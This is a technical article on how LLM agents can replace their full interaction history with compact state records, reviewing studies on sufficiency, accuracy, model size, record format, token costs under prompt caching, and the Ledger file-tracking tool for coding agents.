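The formula needs the probability of every outcome and every observation. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that an agent without this perfect knowledge of the system can't compute a belief state. *PABU* (2026) applies the point to language-model agents, saying that an ideal way to condense the history exists in principle but is unknown in practice. A developer can't list every state that a customer's database might be in, let alone give each a probability.

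Sinha and Mahajan describe what a simpler record must do instead. It loses nothing if it meets two conditions:

- It predicts the reward of each possible action as well as the full history does.
- It predicts its own next value as well as the full history does.

A state record must contain enough information to update itself correctly, a condition that is easy to overlook. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, study logs in which sources of different rank grant and withdraw permission to write to a database. A withdrawal has no effect if a higher-ranked source issued the grant. The entry "may write: yes" is enough to answer a request now, but when a withdrawal arrives, the agent also needs to know the rank of the source that issued the grant. The record therefore needs to include that rank, along with the grant's expiry date. Showing the agent only the most recent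 steps is also insufficient, because the grant may be older than those steps.

Most written records also leave out uncertainty. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes how to restore some of it by training a model to write its beliefs as short claims, each with a probability. The agent could then record that item_12 is probably on shelf 7. But the probabilities are the model's own estimates, and the classical result applies only to correctly computed ones.

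Models also make mistakes when they update a written belief. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), three models played Wordle, Mastermind, two guessing games and a customer-service task, with 40 instances of each. At every step the model rewrote its beliefs, then chose an action from those beliefs alone. Success was lower than with the full history by up to 50 percent for DeepSeek V3, 58 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the game. The models left out clues, reasoned wrongly about new ones and sometimes invented past events, and these errors carried over into later beliefs. A contradictory clue could lead a model to correct an error, but only after it had wasted turns. These are older models, and the strongest of them had the smallest drop in success, so current ones may do better.

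Finally, the classical result is about an agent that makes the best possible decisions, which no language model does. A record could contain everything needed but in a form that a particular model uses badly, or it could leave out a detail that the model would have ignored. A developer therefore has to test the record with the model that will use it.

### Sufficiency as an unchanged success rate

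Chittepu and colleagues use such a test to define a sufficient state record. They measure a fixed agent's success rate with the full history. A record is sufficient if the same agent keeps that success rate when it sees the record instead, and the ideal record is the smallest one that passes. The test requires only the ability to run the agent many times, not knowledge of how the world works.

They compare three versions of the criterion. Let J(history) and J(record) be the agent's success rates when it is given the history and the record, respectively, and let δ be the largest difference between them that the designer will tolerate.

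- Same behaviour: at each step, the two agents choose each action with nearly the same probability. The differences, summed over the whole task, come to at most δ.
- Same performance: the success rates differ by at most δ in either direction.
- No worse performance: J(history) − J(record) is at most δ.

Any record that passes the behaviour test also passes the other two. If using the record shifts a probability of 0.02 from one action to another at some step, the chance of eventual success changes by at most 0.02, so the gap in success can't exceed the differences in behaviour summed over all steps. Any record that passes the performance test also passes the "no worse" test, which differs only in allowing improvements. Because each looser test accepts every record that the stricter one does, its smallest acceptable record is the same size or smaller.

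The warehouse example shows why the looser criteria are useful. An arriving item can go on any empty shelf. The agent might tend to use shelves near the last one it filled when it sees the history, but take the lowest-numbered empty shelf when it sees the record. The behaviour test would reject this record even though every order still ships correctly. If switching to the record also raised the success rate from 80 to 92 percent, the performance test with a tolerance of 5 points would reject it too, because the rate changed by 12 points.

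Chittepu and colleagues use the "no worse" criterion, but it covers only what the success measure includes. An agent that completes its tasks still passes if it makes twice as many moves or breaks a rule the measure doesn't include.

### A search for small records

To find such records, Chittepu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search over short Python programs that update the record after each step. The search started from one simple program that just accumulated what had happened. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made a new program by editing one of the better candidates or merging two. It worked from comments by a second instance of the model, which compared runs that used the record with runs that used the full history.

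The agent, also GPT-5.6 Luna, then tried the new program on practice tasks. To qualify, the program had to keep at least 90 percent of the full-history success rate and use less input than the starting program. A program that failed got up to three rounds of repair. The search compared qualifying programs on success and size, counting 100 fewer tokens per call as equal to five percentage points of success. It ran for ten rounds per task type in ALFWorld and five in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. The model's first program qualified in only two of the ten task types, and the whole search took 5,948 practice runs.

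The finished programs are readable. The one for ALFWorld's Pick & Place tasks records where the agent is, what it is holding, which places it has searched and which phase of the task it is in. When the agent finds the target object, the program changes the phase to "pickup" and deletes the list of places left to search.

The next table compares the two kinds of input on tasks that the search had not used. Success rates are averages over three runs.

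| Task type | Tasks | Success with history | Success with record | Change in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 47 | 99% | 96% | −71% |
| Look in Light | 19 | 98% | 100% | −17% |
| Clean & Place | 46 | 70% | 73% | −53% |
| Heat & Place | 27 | 78% | 85% | −69% |
| Cool & Place | 34 | 75% | 73% | −70% |
| Two Objects | 29 | 92% | 89% | −7% |
| Lifespan | 12 | 86% | 92% | −48% |
| Forces | 12 | 64% | 69% | +5% |
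| Classification | 16 | 44% | 46% | −57% |
| Genetics | 12 | 69% | 86% | −38% |

The first six types are from ALFWorld and the last four from ScienceWorld. Over all 254 tasks, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the record, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.8 to +5.3, so the record may have slightly lowered success. Shorter input alone does not explain the result. When the agent saw only its latest steps, cut to about the same length as the record, its success rate was 10 points lower.

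On both Two Objects and Forces, the search ended with a program that simply keeps the last 40 steps. A short automatic search may miss a compact record even when one exists. For Two Objects, a person could easily write one that notes which object is already in place.

The results for single task types are weak evidence because the held-out sets are small. The 17-point gain on Genetics is two tasks out of 12. The scores on Forces give a rough idea of the noise. Its runs ended after 40 steps, so the record and the history contained the same events, yet the full-history agent scored 42, 92 and 58 percent in its three runs.

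The histories were also short, with full-history prompts averaging between 260 and 561 tokens per call, so even the 71 percent cut saved only about 200 tokens. Chittepu and colleagues also tried BabyAI, a game of finding objects in a grid of rooms, where a run can last 576 steps. The record cut the average input in that game by 95 percent, from 3,967 tokens to 218. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but with only 50 held-out tasks, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

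Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of fields at a time from the agent. On Clean & Place, hiding the fields that marked objects as already clean cut success from 73 to 4 percent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. Those fields had never appeared in the model's reasoning, so reading an agent's reasoning is a poor way to decide which fields to leave out of a hand-designed record.

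In the other test, a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, used the ALFWorld records unchanged. Its overall success rate was 1.5 points lower than with the full history, which is within the margin of error. On Look in Light, its success rate fell from 95 to 84 percent, a difference of only two tasks out of 19. Even so, a record that is enough for one model may not be enough for another, so a developer who changes the model should repeat the test.

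### When nobody knows the fields in advance

Badhe and colleagues, whose SKILL.state scaffold discards the history, list three cases in which a state record cannot replace it. One is a task where nobody foresaw what kinds of facts would be relevant.

Suppose the warehouse record has one field per shelf, for the item on it. At step 20 the agent tries to store item_31 on shelf 9 but receives a message that the item is too heavy for that shelf, so it puts the item elsewhere. The record has no field for weight limits, so it still shows shelf 9 as empty. When an even heavier item arrives at step 60, the agent tries shelf 9 again. With the history, it could have read the earlier message about the weight limit.

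A designer can add a general field for notes or let the agent create new fields. Badhe and colleagues used the same five fields for a set of 100 hacking puzzles, including "tested_hypotheses" and a summary of past commands. Such fields can hold facts that nobody planned for, as long as the model identifies them as worth recording. The search that Chittepu and colleagues used to find programs could invent fields, but a finished program is less flexible because it keeps only what its code looks for.

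### When a detail matters only later

Sometimes the record lacks a fact it could easily have held, because nothing suggested at the time that anyone would need it. Suppose item_12 arrives on truck 9 at step 3, and the agent records only the item's shelf. At step 180 the agent receives an alert that the cooling on truck 9 had failed and that nothing the truck delivered may leave the warehouse. When a customer orders item_12 at step 181, the agent ships it. Adding a truck field to the record at step 180 would be too late, because the text of step 3 is gone.

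Guo and Guo observed a model discarding facts this way. They had Qwen2.5-14B, a small older model, keep a written ledger of permissions and rewrite it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The model had dropped entries it treated as inactive, even though the final ledgers used only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. Dropped entries never came back, and only 8 of 80 final ledgers mentioned the permission the question was about.

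Similar losses appear in memory systems for chatbots. *MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) compared several on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Mem0, which picks out important facts as the conversation goes along, scored 14 to 22 points below a model that read the entire conversation, depending on the model. Some of that gap may come from failures to find stored facts. Luo and colleagues' own system also keeps the original messages and goes back to them when its stored facts can't answer a question. An agent can do the same if its scaffold keeps a searchable log.

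### When the task is about the past

In the remaining case, the task is about the history itself. Suppose the owner of item_12 pays a fee each time the warehouse moves it, and asks the agent for the bill at the end of the month. The record shows only that the item is now on shelf 7, so the agent can't use it to work out how many times the item was moved.

If the designer knows about the fee from the start, it is enough to add a count of each item's moves to the current state. Counters are not enough if the owner may ask anything about the past, such as why the item moved on Tuesday or which commands the warehouse refused. Under Mehrotra and colleagues' definition, two histories can share a record only if every allowed question has the same answer for both. If every question about the past is allowed, no two different histories can share a record, so a sufficient record must contain as much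 information as the history itself.

### Questions to ask before dropping the history

- Could two different histories leave the same record but call for different actions later? It helps to go through the rarer requests, such as returns, recalls, cancellations and complaints.
- Can the agent update every field correctly from the record and the next observation alone? A permission without its rank or expiry date fails here.
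- Does the record show which entries are uncertain, so that the agent knows when to check?
- Where would the agent put a kind of fact that nobody planned for?
- Will anyone ask the agent what happened, or why?
- Does the agent succeed as often with the record as with the history, using the same model and runs as long as the real ones? Chittepu and colleagues ran 254 tasks three times each and still had a margin of about 3.5 points either way.
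- How much loss is acceptable? A tolerance of 10 percent may suit a household game, but it could be far too generous for an agent that issues refunds.
- If the record turns out to lack something, can the agent still get at the original text?

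## Comparing the designs on accuracy and cost

To measure the effect of a state record, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks and change only what they show it at each step. If one agent scores 74 percent with its full history and a different agent scores 94 percent with a state record, the gap may be due to the record, but it may also be due to a better model, clearer instructions or easier tasks.

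### What has to stay the same

A comparison should use the same model, settings, instructions, tools and tasks for every design. It should also control for prompt length. A state record is usually much shorter than the history, so it could score better just because the prompt is shorter. Researchers can test this by cutting the history to the length of the record.

Switching from history-only to state-only adds a record of the current state and removes the history, so comparing those two designs alone can't separate the two effects. The combined design includes both the record and the history. Comparing it with history-only measures the effect of adding the record, and comparing it with state-only measures the effect of removing the history.

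How to interpret a low score also depends on who writes the record. If a model writes it, the model may have kept a bad record or used a good one badly. In a simulated world, researchers can supply a perfect record, which rules out the first explanation.

### State-only agents on long runs

Badhe and colleagues compared all three designs in the simulated warehouse. In their state-only scaffold, SKILL.state, the model's reply includes a block of JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with a patch for the record and a command. When maintenance forces item_12 off shelf 42, it looks like this:

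```
{
  "state_patch": {"shelf_42": null, "shelf_7": "item_12"},
  "action": "Move item_12 shelf_42 shelf_7"
}
```

The value null deletes the entry for shelf 42, and entries not in the patch stay as they were. If the patch is malformed, the scaffold restores the old record and the model tries again. This doesn't catch factual errors, since a patch that puts item_12 on shelf 8 by mistake is still valid.

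The main test ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on five random sequences of events for each run length. The score is the share of events the agent handled with a correct command, and a mistake does not end the run. Badhe and colleagues also tested a summary design, which shows the model the last three steps and a summary of everything before them.

| Steps | History-only | Summary | Combined | State-only |
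|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

At 200 steps, adding a record to the history raised the score by 14 points, and then removing the history raised it by another 6. History-only scores varied far more between sequences than state-only scores, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.02.

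The warehouse suits a state record unusually well because orders are as likely as arrivals, so it never fills up. By a rough calculation, it holds only about ten items after 200 steps, so the state-only prompt stayed at about 1,800 characters however long the run was. If the warehouse kept filling, the record would grow too.

A second simulation, of a software repository, was harder because one action can change several entries. For instance, merging a proposed change alters the main branch and deletes another branch. The combined design scored higher than the state-only design at 25 steps (0.94 to 0.88), but the state-only design scored higher at 50 steps (0.86 to 0.74) and at 100 (0.78 to 0.63).

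The size of that lead is uncertain. Badhe and colleagues report the 50-step repository test again as the starting point of another experiment, where the combined design scored 0.88 and state-only scored 0.90. The gap was therefore 12 points in one set of runs and 2 points in the other.

They also ran two public benchmarks with the same model. In InterCode CTF, the agent types commands on a Linux computer to find a hidden piece of text. In τ-Bench, it serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by looking up and changing database entries.

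| Benchmark | History-only | Summary | Combined | State-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF | 43.2% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 54.2% |
| τ-Bench, retail | 48.2% | 29.9% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| τ-Bench, airline | 21.8% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 32.4% |

State-only had the highest success rate on all three benchmarks. InterCode has 100 puzzles, so a success rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the ranking is more convincing than any single gap. The consistency across three quite different sets of tasks is stronger evidence than the warehouse result, because none of these benchmarks was built to suit a state record.

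### Adding the record or removing the history

Badhe and colleagues argue that old text in the prompt misleads the model. Two of their experiments test this, with conflicting results.

In the first test, Badhe and colleagues added 5, 20 or 50 irrelevant messages, such as robots' battery levels, to every observation in a 50-step warehouse run. The history-only score fell from 0.68 with 5 messages to 0.53 with 50. State-only still scored 0.98 with 50, which they attribute to the messages never reaching later prompts. But the combined agent carried all of those messages in its history and also scored 0.98, and the summary agent scored 0.96. Having an up-to-date account to consult seems to have protected the agents from noise. The repository test gave a similar result. With 50 messages per step, history-only fell to 0.11, while combined scored 0.78 and state-only 0.80.

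In the second experiment, someone changed the world without the agent's knowledge, for example by moving an item, and the agent then received an alert about the change. The state-only agent acted correctly straight away. The other three designs kept acting on the old facts for 5 to 8 steps in the warehouse and 8 to 14 in the repository. The combined agent also had a state record, so this time the history seems to have caused the delay. No design correctly handled a cancelled order or a closed change request.

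The combined agent was at a disadvantage, though, because its instructions told it to update the record "if necessary", whereas the state-only agent had to return a patch at every step. If the combined agent skipped updates, its prompt contained an outdated record as well as the old history. The prompt also included all of its earlier reasoning. These differences may also explain why adding a record to the history didn't help on InterCode. A fairer test would require a patch at every step in both designs.

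Shorter prompts alone don't explain the gains. Badhe and colleagues cut the other designs to about the length of the state-only prompt and ran them in the warehouse for 100 steps:

| What the model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0.84 |
| Only the most recent steps | 0.18 |
| The history after a tool called LLMLingua had deleted predictable words | 0.22 |
| A summary with a length limit | 0.52 |
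| The state record | 0.94 |

The paper gives the limit as 1,800 tokens in one place and 1,800 characters in another. It must be characters, because each of these short-prompt runs used only about 62,000 to 65,000 tokens in all. An agent that sees only the last few steps can't find an item it stored 60 steps ago, so a low score was inevitable. Chittepu and colleagues found a smaller gap, 10 points, with the same kind of control. Their gap was widest, at 25.5 points, on the Pick & Place tasks, where the matching length left room for only two past steps.

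The unlimited summary design is a poor guide to summarizing in general. At 200 steps, its prompts averaged 84,000 characters, compared with 48,000 for the full history. A summary plus three recent steps should be far shorter than the history it replaces, so either the summary must have grown far too long or the scaffold kept more text than intended. The history-only token counts are also irregular, rising sevenfold between 50 and 100 steps but only doubling between 100 and 200. If the history grows steadily, a run twice as long should use roughly four times as many tokens.

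### Small models lose entries

The state-only design depends on the model to write good patches. With Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model that anyone can download, the state-only score fell from 0.98 at 10 steps to 0.42 at 100 steps, where the combined design also scored 0.42 and history-only scored 0.21. With the smaller Qwen-3-8B, state-only scored 0.34 and combined scored 0.31. A state record still helped these models, but removing the history improved their scores little or not at all on the longest runs.

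In 68 percent of its errors, Gemma overwrote or deleted entries it should have kept. In another 20 percent it used the wrong data type, such as a list where the record needed a dictionary, and in 12 percent it produced faulty JSON. Badhe and colleagues suggest forcing the model to produce valid output. That would fix the faulty JSON and perhaps the wrong types, but not necessarily the lost entries, because a patch that drops an entry can still be valid JSON.

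Two changes to the scaffold might help more. The record could give each shelf its own top-level entry, because if all shelves share a single entry, a simple merge replaces the record of the whole warehouse with whatever the model wrote for that entry. The scaffold could also check patches against the agent's commands and reject any patch that removes an item the agent didn't ship or move.

### When the record is perfect

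*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) used software instead of the model to write the record. It tested an agent in three simple games in which software can compute the exact state at every step. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list by position, and every deletion shifts the items after it. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a particular value, and in GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The agent played with the history alone, the exact state alone, or both.

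The main tests used four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models win short games easily, so Rakhsha and colleagues gave them longer games until all four sizes succeeded about equally often. At these lengths, the perfect state helped the larger models more than the smaller ones. Removing the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion.

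Removing the history didn't deprive the larger models of any fact they needed, because the supplied state was always enough to choose the best move. They may have used the history in other ways, for instance to continue an earlier plan. Among the games, removing the history helped most in ListWorld, where the old positions are misleading, and hurt in GridWorld, where knowing which way one came may help. In ListWorld, it helped every size of Qwen3 and of Google's Gemma 3, but GPT-4o did slightly worse without its history.

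This is almost the reverse of what Badhe and colleagues found. In their tests, the stronger model gained from losing its history and the small ones hardly did. The difference may come from who wrote the record. A small model can benefit when a short, correct account replaces a long history, but still be bad at keeping such an account itself. The tasks also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

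*State Design Matters*, by Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), measured how much worse a model performs when it writes its own account of the current state. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between pegs, and the score is the share of disks on the right peg at the end. The best next move depends only on where the disks are now, so a perfect account of their positions is enough to choose it.

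| Model | Full history | Model's own summary | Perfect summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The first two models improved when a summary replaced the history, and improved further when the summary had no mistakes. The smallest model did not benefit even from a summary without mistakes.

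Results were mixed where the summary had to preserve more detail. In Messenger, a game about delivering a message while avoiding an enemy, DeepSeek-R1-14B's score rose from 0.53 to perfect when it used its own summaries, which were limited to 25 tokens. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 80 to 40 percent on a door-opening task, but with only ten runs per condition, that drop could be chance.

### Newer models and reasoning

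The models in *LUMINA* are dated and ran with their built-in reasoning mode off. More recent experiments suggest that reasoning changes how much a record helps.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, simulated a user who leads an agent through a purchasing project over 44 messages. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a step that is already finished. The agent succeeds only if it does every requested step exactly once, does nothing that is blocked or cancelled, and repeats a step only on an explicit order. In one version the agent had just the conversation. In another it also received an accurate checklist with every message, which makes this a combined design with a perfect record. Each figure comes from 128 projects:

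| Model | Reasoning | Project | Conversation only | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | off | 10 steps | 25% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | off | 15 steps | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 10 steps | 38% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 15 steps | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 10 steps | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 15 steps | 63% | 88% |

Only the gains of 17 and 25 points are statistically significant. Reasoning made the checklist unnecessary for the shorter projects, but the two worked best together for the longer ones, which also had more dependencies between steps.

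Without reasoning, the model often ignored the checklist. In one run, the user mentioned a finished step again under a new order number. The agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, then did it again. The success rate on the 10-step projects rose to 84 percent when the scaffold told the model what the state meant for the current message, for example that the step was already done. It rose to 98 percent when software also blocked any action that contradicted the state.

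Clear instructions can matter as much as the design. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in 16 of 32 projects when it used reasoning and had only the conversation. When the instructions also stated that each step happens once, it succeeded in all 32. A developer who compares designs using vague instructions may credit the state record with providing information that one more sentence in the instructions would have provided.

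Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether a perfect record can replace reasoning. Their agent moves files, some of which are locked. It is sometimes told that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked, so it has to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with about 2 percent when it did. Giving the model an accurate table of every file's lock and location did not bring the same benefit. The newer Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

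The experiment also bears on whether to drop old reasoning from the prompt, as SKILL.state does. In eight-turn runs, dropping it made almost no difference to a Qwen3-8B agent that reasoned afresh each time. In sixteen-turn runs, the violation rate was 4.6 percent without the old reasoning and 1.7 percent with it.

But old notes can also mislead an agent that doesn't reason. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 moments when an earlier note correctly listed a file as unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 without them.

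Neither of these studies removed the history completely. The most recent evidence on removing it comes from Chittepu and colleagues, whose GPT-5.6 Luna agent did about as well with a small program-written record as with its history. The models that Lidayan and colleagues tested in 2025 wrote their own beliefs instead. When they did much worse with those beliefs alone than with the full history, giving them both generally helped. The history let them notice a mistaken belief earlier and work out the right one again. None of these studies used the most capable models of late 2026, which may keep better records and cope better with long histories.

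A scaffold can also link the record to the history. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps references from state entries to the original tool outputs, which the agent can look up later.

### The form of the record

Wong and colleagues gave models the same Hanoi disk positions in four forms: a sentence, a tagged list, a dictionary like the JSON record in SKILL.state, and a grid of numbers. Plain sentences were the safest choice. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 with sentences, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the grid. Some models mistook the grid's −1, which marks an empty place, for a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B did better with the dictionary than with sentences (0.45 against 0.33), but the difference was not statistically significant.

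These scores are noisy. With the full history, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.46 on the puzzle in one experiment and 0.35 in another. The models are also small or old, and Gemini 3 Flash had no obvious trouble with JSON in the warehouse. Still, it takes little work to try the same record in two forms with the model that will use it.

A further test compared maps a model draws with maps it receives. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find and pick up objects in a grid of rooms. It succeeded 24 percent of the time with a text description, 68 percent when it also drew its own map in text characters, and 16 percent when it received a perfect map instead. Wong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from drawing the map, which makes the model work out where things are. The model may also have been unfamiliar with the supplied map's layout.

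Zhang and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-235B without reasoning. It succeeded in 70 percent of the 10-step projects when it kept its own list of finished steps, compared with 55 percent when it received the accurate checklist. A record that a model writes can therefore both store facts and prompt the model to think about them. An agent that already reasons at every step needs that prompting less.

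### What each design costs

Suppose an agent has 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions, each step adds 500 tokens, and the state record takes up 1,000. Let F be the fixed text, n the new text per step, S the record and T the number of steps. The total input over the run is then:

History-only: T × F + n × T(T + 1)/2

State-only: T × (F + S + n)

Over 200 steps, the history-only agent sends 400,000 tokens of instructions and 10.05 million tokens of history, or 10.45 million in all. The state-only agent sends 3,500 tokens per step, or 0.70 million in all, about one-fifteenth as many.

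Prompt caching narrows the cost gap, because only 102,000 of the history-only run's 10.45 million tokens are new. On many models, Anthropic has charged a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, and 1.25 times the normal price for text it stores in the cache for five minutes. At those prices, the history-only run costs as much as 1.16 million tokens at the normal price. The state-only run can cache only its instructions, so its cost falls less, to the equivalent of 0.34 million tokens. The gap therefore shrinks from about 15-fold to about 3-fold.

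It almost disappears on the newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, so cached text costs a fortieth of the normal input price. The next table uses the $8 input price throughout and assumes the usual surcharge for storing text in the cache. The record changes at every step.

| Design | No caching | Cached text at a tenth | Cached text at a fortieth |
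|---|---|---|---|
| History-only | $83.60 | $9.30 | $3.09 |
| Combined, record before the history | $85.20 | $82.34 | $82.10 |
| Combined, record after the history | $85.20 | $10.90 | $4.69 |
| State-only | $5.60 | $2.74 | $2.50 |

Putting the record before the history is the most expensive mistake in the table, because it stops the provider from reusing the cached history. Moving the record to the end cuts the cost from about $82 to less than $5.

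History-only can be the cheapest design in short runs. With the numbers above, state-only becomes cheaper after 5 steps without caching, after 36 steps if cached text costs a tenth of the uncached price, and after 141 steps if it costs a fortieth. With a larger record or shorter observations, state-only would take more steps to become cheaper.

Published token counts need the same correction. Chittepu and colleagues report that in BabyAI, their game with the longest runs, the record cut the input from 1.89 million tokens per run to 66,000, a 29-fold saving. Part of that saving came from shorter runs, which the figures imply took about 300 calls with the record and about 480 with the history. If cached tokens cost a fortieth of the normal price, the 1.89 million tokens would cost about as much as 76,000 at full price, and the record would save only about 13 percent. Badhe and colleagues report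 a 16-fold saving over the combined design at 100 steps, but that is also in tokens, and the saving in money depends on the cache.

### Output tokens and expired caches

The model also has to write the state record, and output tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 cost five times as much as input tokens. In the last column of the table, state-only saves $0.59 over history-only, but an extra 74 output tokens per step would cancel that saving. A patch that moves one item is shorter than 74 tokens, but rewriting the whole 1,000-token record at every step would cost $8 in output alone.

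Replacing an agent's history with its written beliefs can raise or lower the cost of reasoning, depending on the model. When Lidayan and colleagues made this change, DeepSeek R1 wrote 24 percent fewer reasoning tokens per step because it no longer had to work out the situation from scratch before each action, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48 percent more.

The record can also be long. In two guessing games, Gemini copied every answer into its beliefs, which made the beliefs longer than the history. In the retail part of τ-Bench, SKILL.state had the longest average prompt of the four designs, although it used the fewest tokens in total. Wong and colleagues found that their summaries shortened the acting model's prompt but raised the total number of tokens, because a separate call read the history and wrote the summary.

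The history-only prices assume that the cache never expires during the run. At step 200, the prompt is 102,000 tokens long. Reading it from the cache costs about 2 cents, but if the cache has expired, processing and storing it again costs about $1.02, a third of the price of the entire run. For a state-only agent, an expired cache costs about 2 cents, because only its 2,000 tokens of instructions have to be stored again.

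Whatever the cache price, a history-only agent with a million-token context window would fill it just before step 2,000 and then have to drop or shorten its history.

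## Choosing who writes the state record

A state record helps only while its entries are correct, and that depends largely on what writes them. The model can write the record itself, as in SKILL.state, where smaller models sometimes overwrote entries they should have kept. A fixed program can work out the record from the agent's actions and their results. The scaffold can also check the environment directly by listing a folder, querying a database or running tests.

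Suppose the record shows item_12 on shelf 7. If the model wrote that entry, it may have done so after issuing a Move command that failed unnoticed. A program that writes the entry only after the warehouse confirms the move avoids this error, but its entry becomes outdated if a worker later carries the item to another shelf. If the worker updates the stock database, a new query gives the right shelf.

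| Writer | What it can record | How it goes wrong | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Anything it can put into words, including plans, guesses and reasons | It records a guess as a fact, loses entries or marks unfinished work as done | A program that tests each update, or a fresh look at the environment |
| A fixed program | Facts that follow mechanically from actions and results | It misses changes that it has no rule for or that someone else made | A replay of the log, or a fresh look at the environment |
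| The environment | How things stand when the scaffold looks, whoever changed them | It holds no plans or reasons, the reading goes out of date, and a test may not cover the fault | A second source, such as a physical stock count |

### Ledger, a program that keeps track of files

A coding agent's history may contain hundreds of file readings and edits, and nothing in it marks which readings still match the files. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Ledger, a program that keeps track of which ones do. The paper cites an earlier study in which agents had already found the file that needed changing in 72 to 81 percent of failed runs, so most of those failures had another cause.

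Ledger sits between the model and the repository, the folder that holds a project's code. It makes no model calls of its own. After each step it updates three kinds of entry:

- An observation record notes which file, or which lines of it, the agent has actually seen. Ledger creates one only if the command succeeded and returned the text of a single file without cutting it short.
- Change counters track edits. Each file has its own counter, which goes up by one when the agent edits that file, and an overall counter goes up after any tracked edit in the repository. Every observation record stores both values from the moment of reading.
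- A command record notes what the agent ran, in a standard form that ignores trivial differences, and whether it was a search, a test, an edit or something else.

Before the model chooses its next action, Ledger adds a short view of these entries to the end of the prompt. The view repeats the task, lists the files the agent edited most recently, and shows which files or lines the agent has read and whether each reading is still current. A reading counts as current only if neither of its counters has changed. Ledger replaces the view each time, so outdated views don't pile up and the history before the view stays in the prompt cache.

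The model then proposes a command, and Ledger checks it against the same entries. Most commands run. If the agent asks for text it has already seen, and that text is unchanged and still in its prompt, Ledger points to the earlier result instead of running the command. If the agent repeats a test without having edited anything, the test runs, but Ledger adds a message that the repeat may be unnecessary.

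In the following example, an agent is fixing a bug in a file called dates.py:

| Step | Command | What Ledger does | Counter for dates.py | Overall counter | Reading of dates.py in the next view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read dates.py | Runs it | 0 | 0 | Current |
| 2 | Read dates.py | Points to the result of step 1 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| 3 | Edit dates.py | Runs it | 1 | 1 | May be out of date |
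| 4 | Read dates.py | Runs it | 1 | 1 | Current |
| 5 | Run the tests | Runs it | 1 | 1 | Current |
| 6 | Run the tests | Runs it and adds a message | 1 | 1 | Current |
| 7 | Edit utils.py | Runs it | 1 | 2 | May be out of date |

Steps 2 and 4 are the same command. At step 2 the stored counters match the present ones, so the old text is still current. At step 4 the record from step 1 still has the file's counter at 0, but the counter is now 1, so the agent has to read the file again. At step 7 Ledger stops marking the reading as current as a precaution, because the repository has changed, even though nothing has touched dates.py since step 4.

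A program that blocks commands can block one the agent needs. Ledger therefore limits how often it intervenes in a task. If it points the agent to an old result and the agent requests the same reading again, Ledger allows it. Ledger never blocks commands that reproduce the reported bug, commands that submit a repair, or commands it can't interpret.

### What Ledger gained

Wang and colleagues tested Ledger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects in which official tests grade the agent's repair. They first used two models with mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold, and then MiniMax M2.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. In this table, a repeated reading is a request for lines that the agent had already received and that had not changed since.

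| Scaffold and model | Solved without Ledger | Solved with Ledger | Change in total cost | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% | 64.2% | −28.9% | 1,875 → 1,421 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 81.0% | −31.8% | 5,840 → 3,790 |
| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% | 78.2% | −24.4% | 5,097 → 4,784 |

Without Ledger, MiniMax M2.5 reread unchanged text almost 12 times per task in the simple scaffold. In Codex, Ledger hardly reduced this rereading, but the cost still fell by a quarter because the runs were shorter. GPT-5 mini with Ledger solved 59 tasks that the plain agent had failed, but failed 19 that the plain agent had solved.

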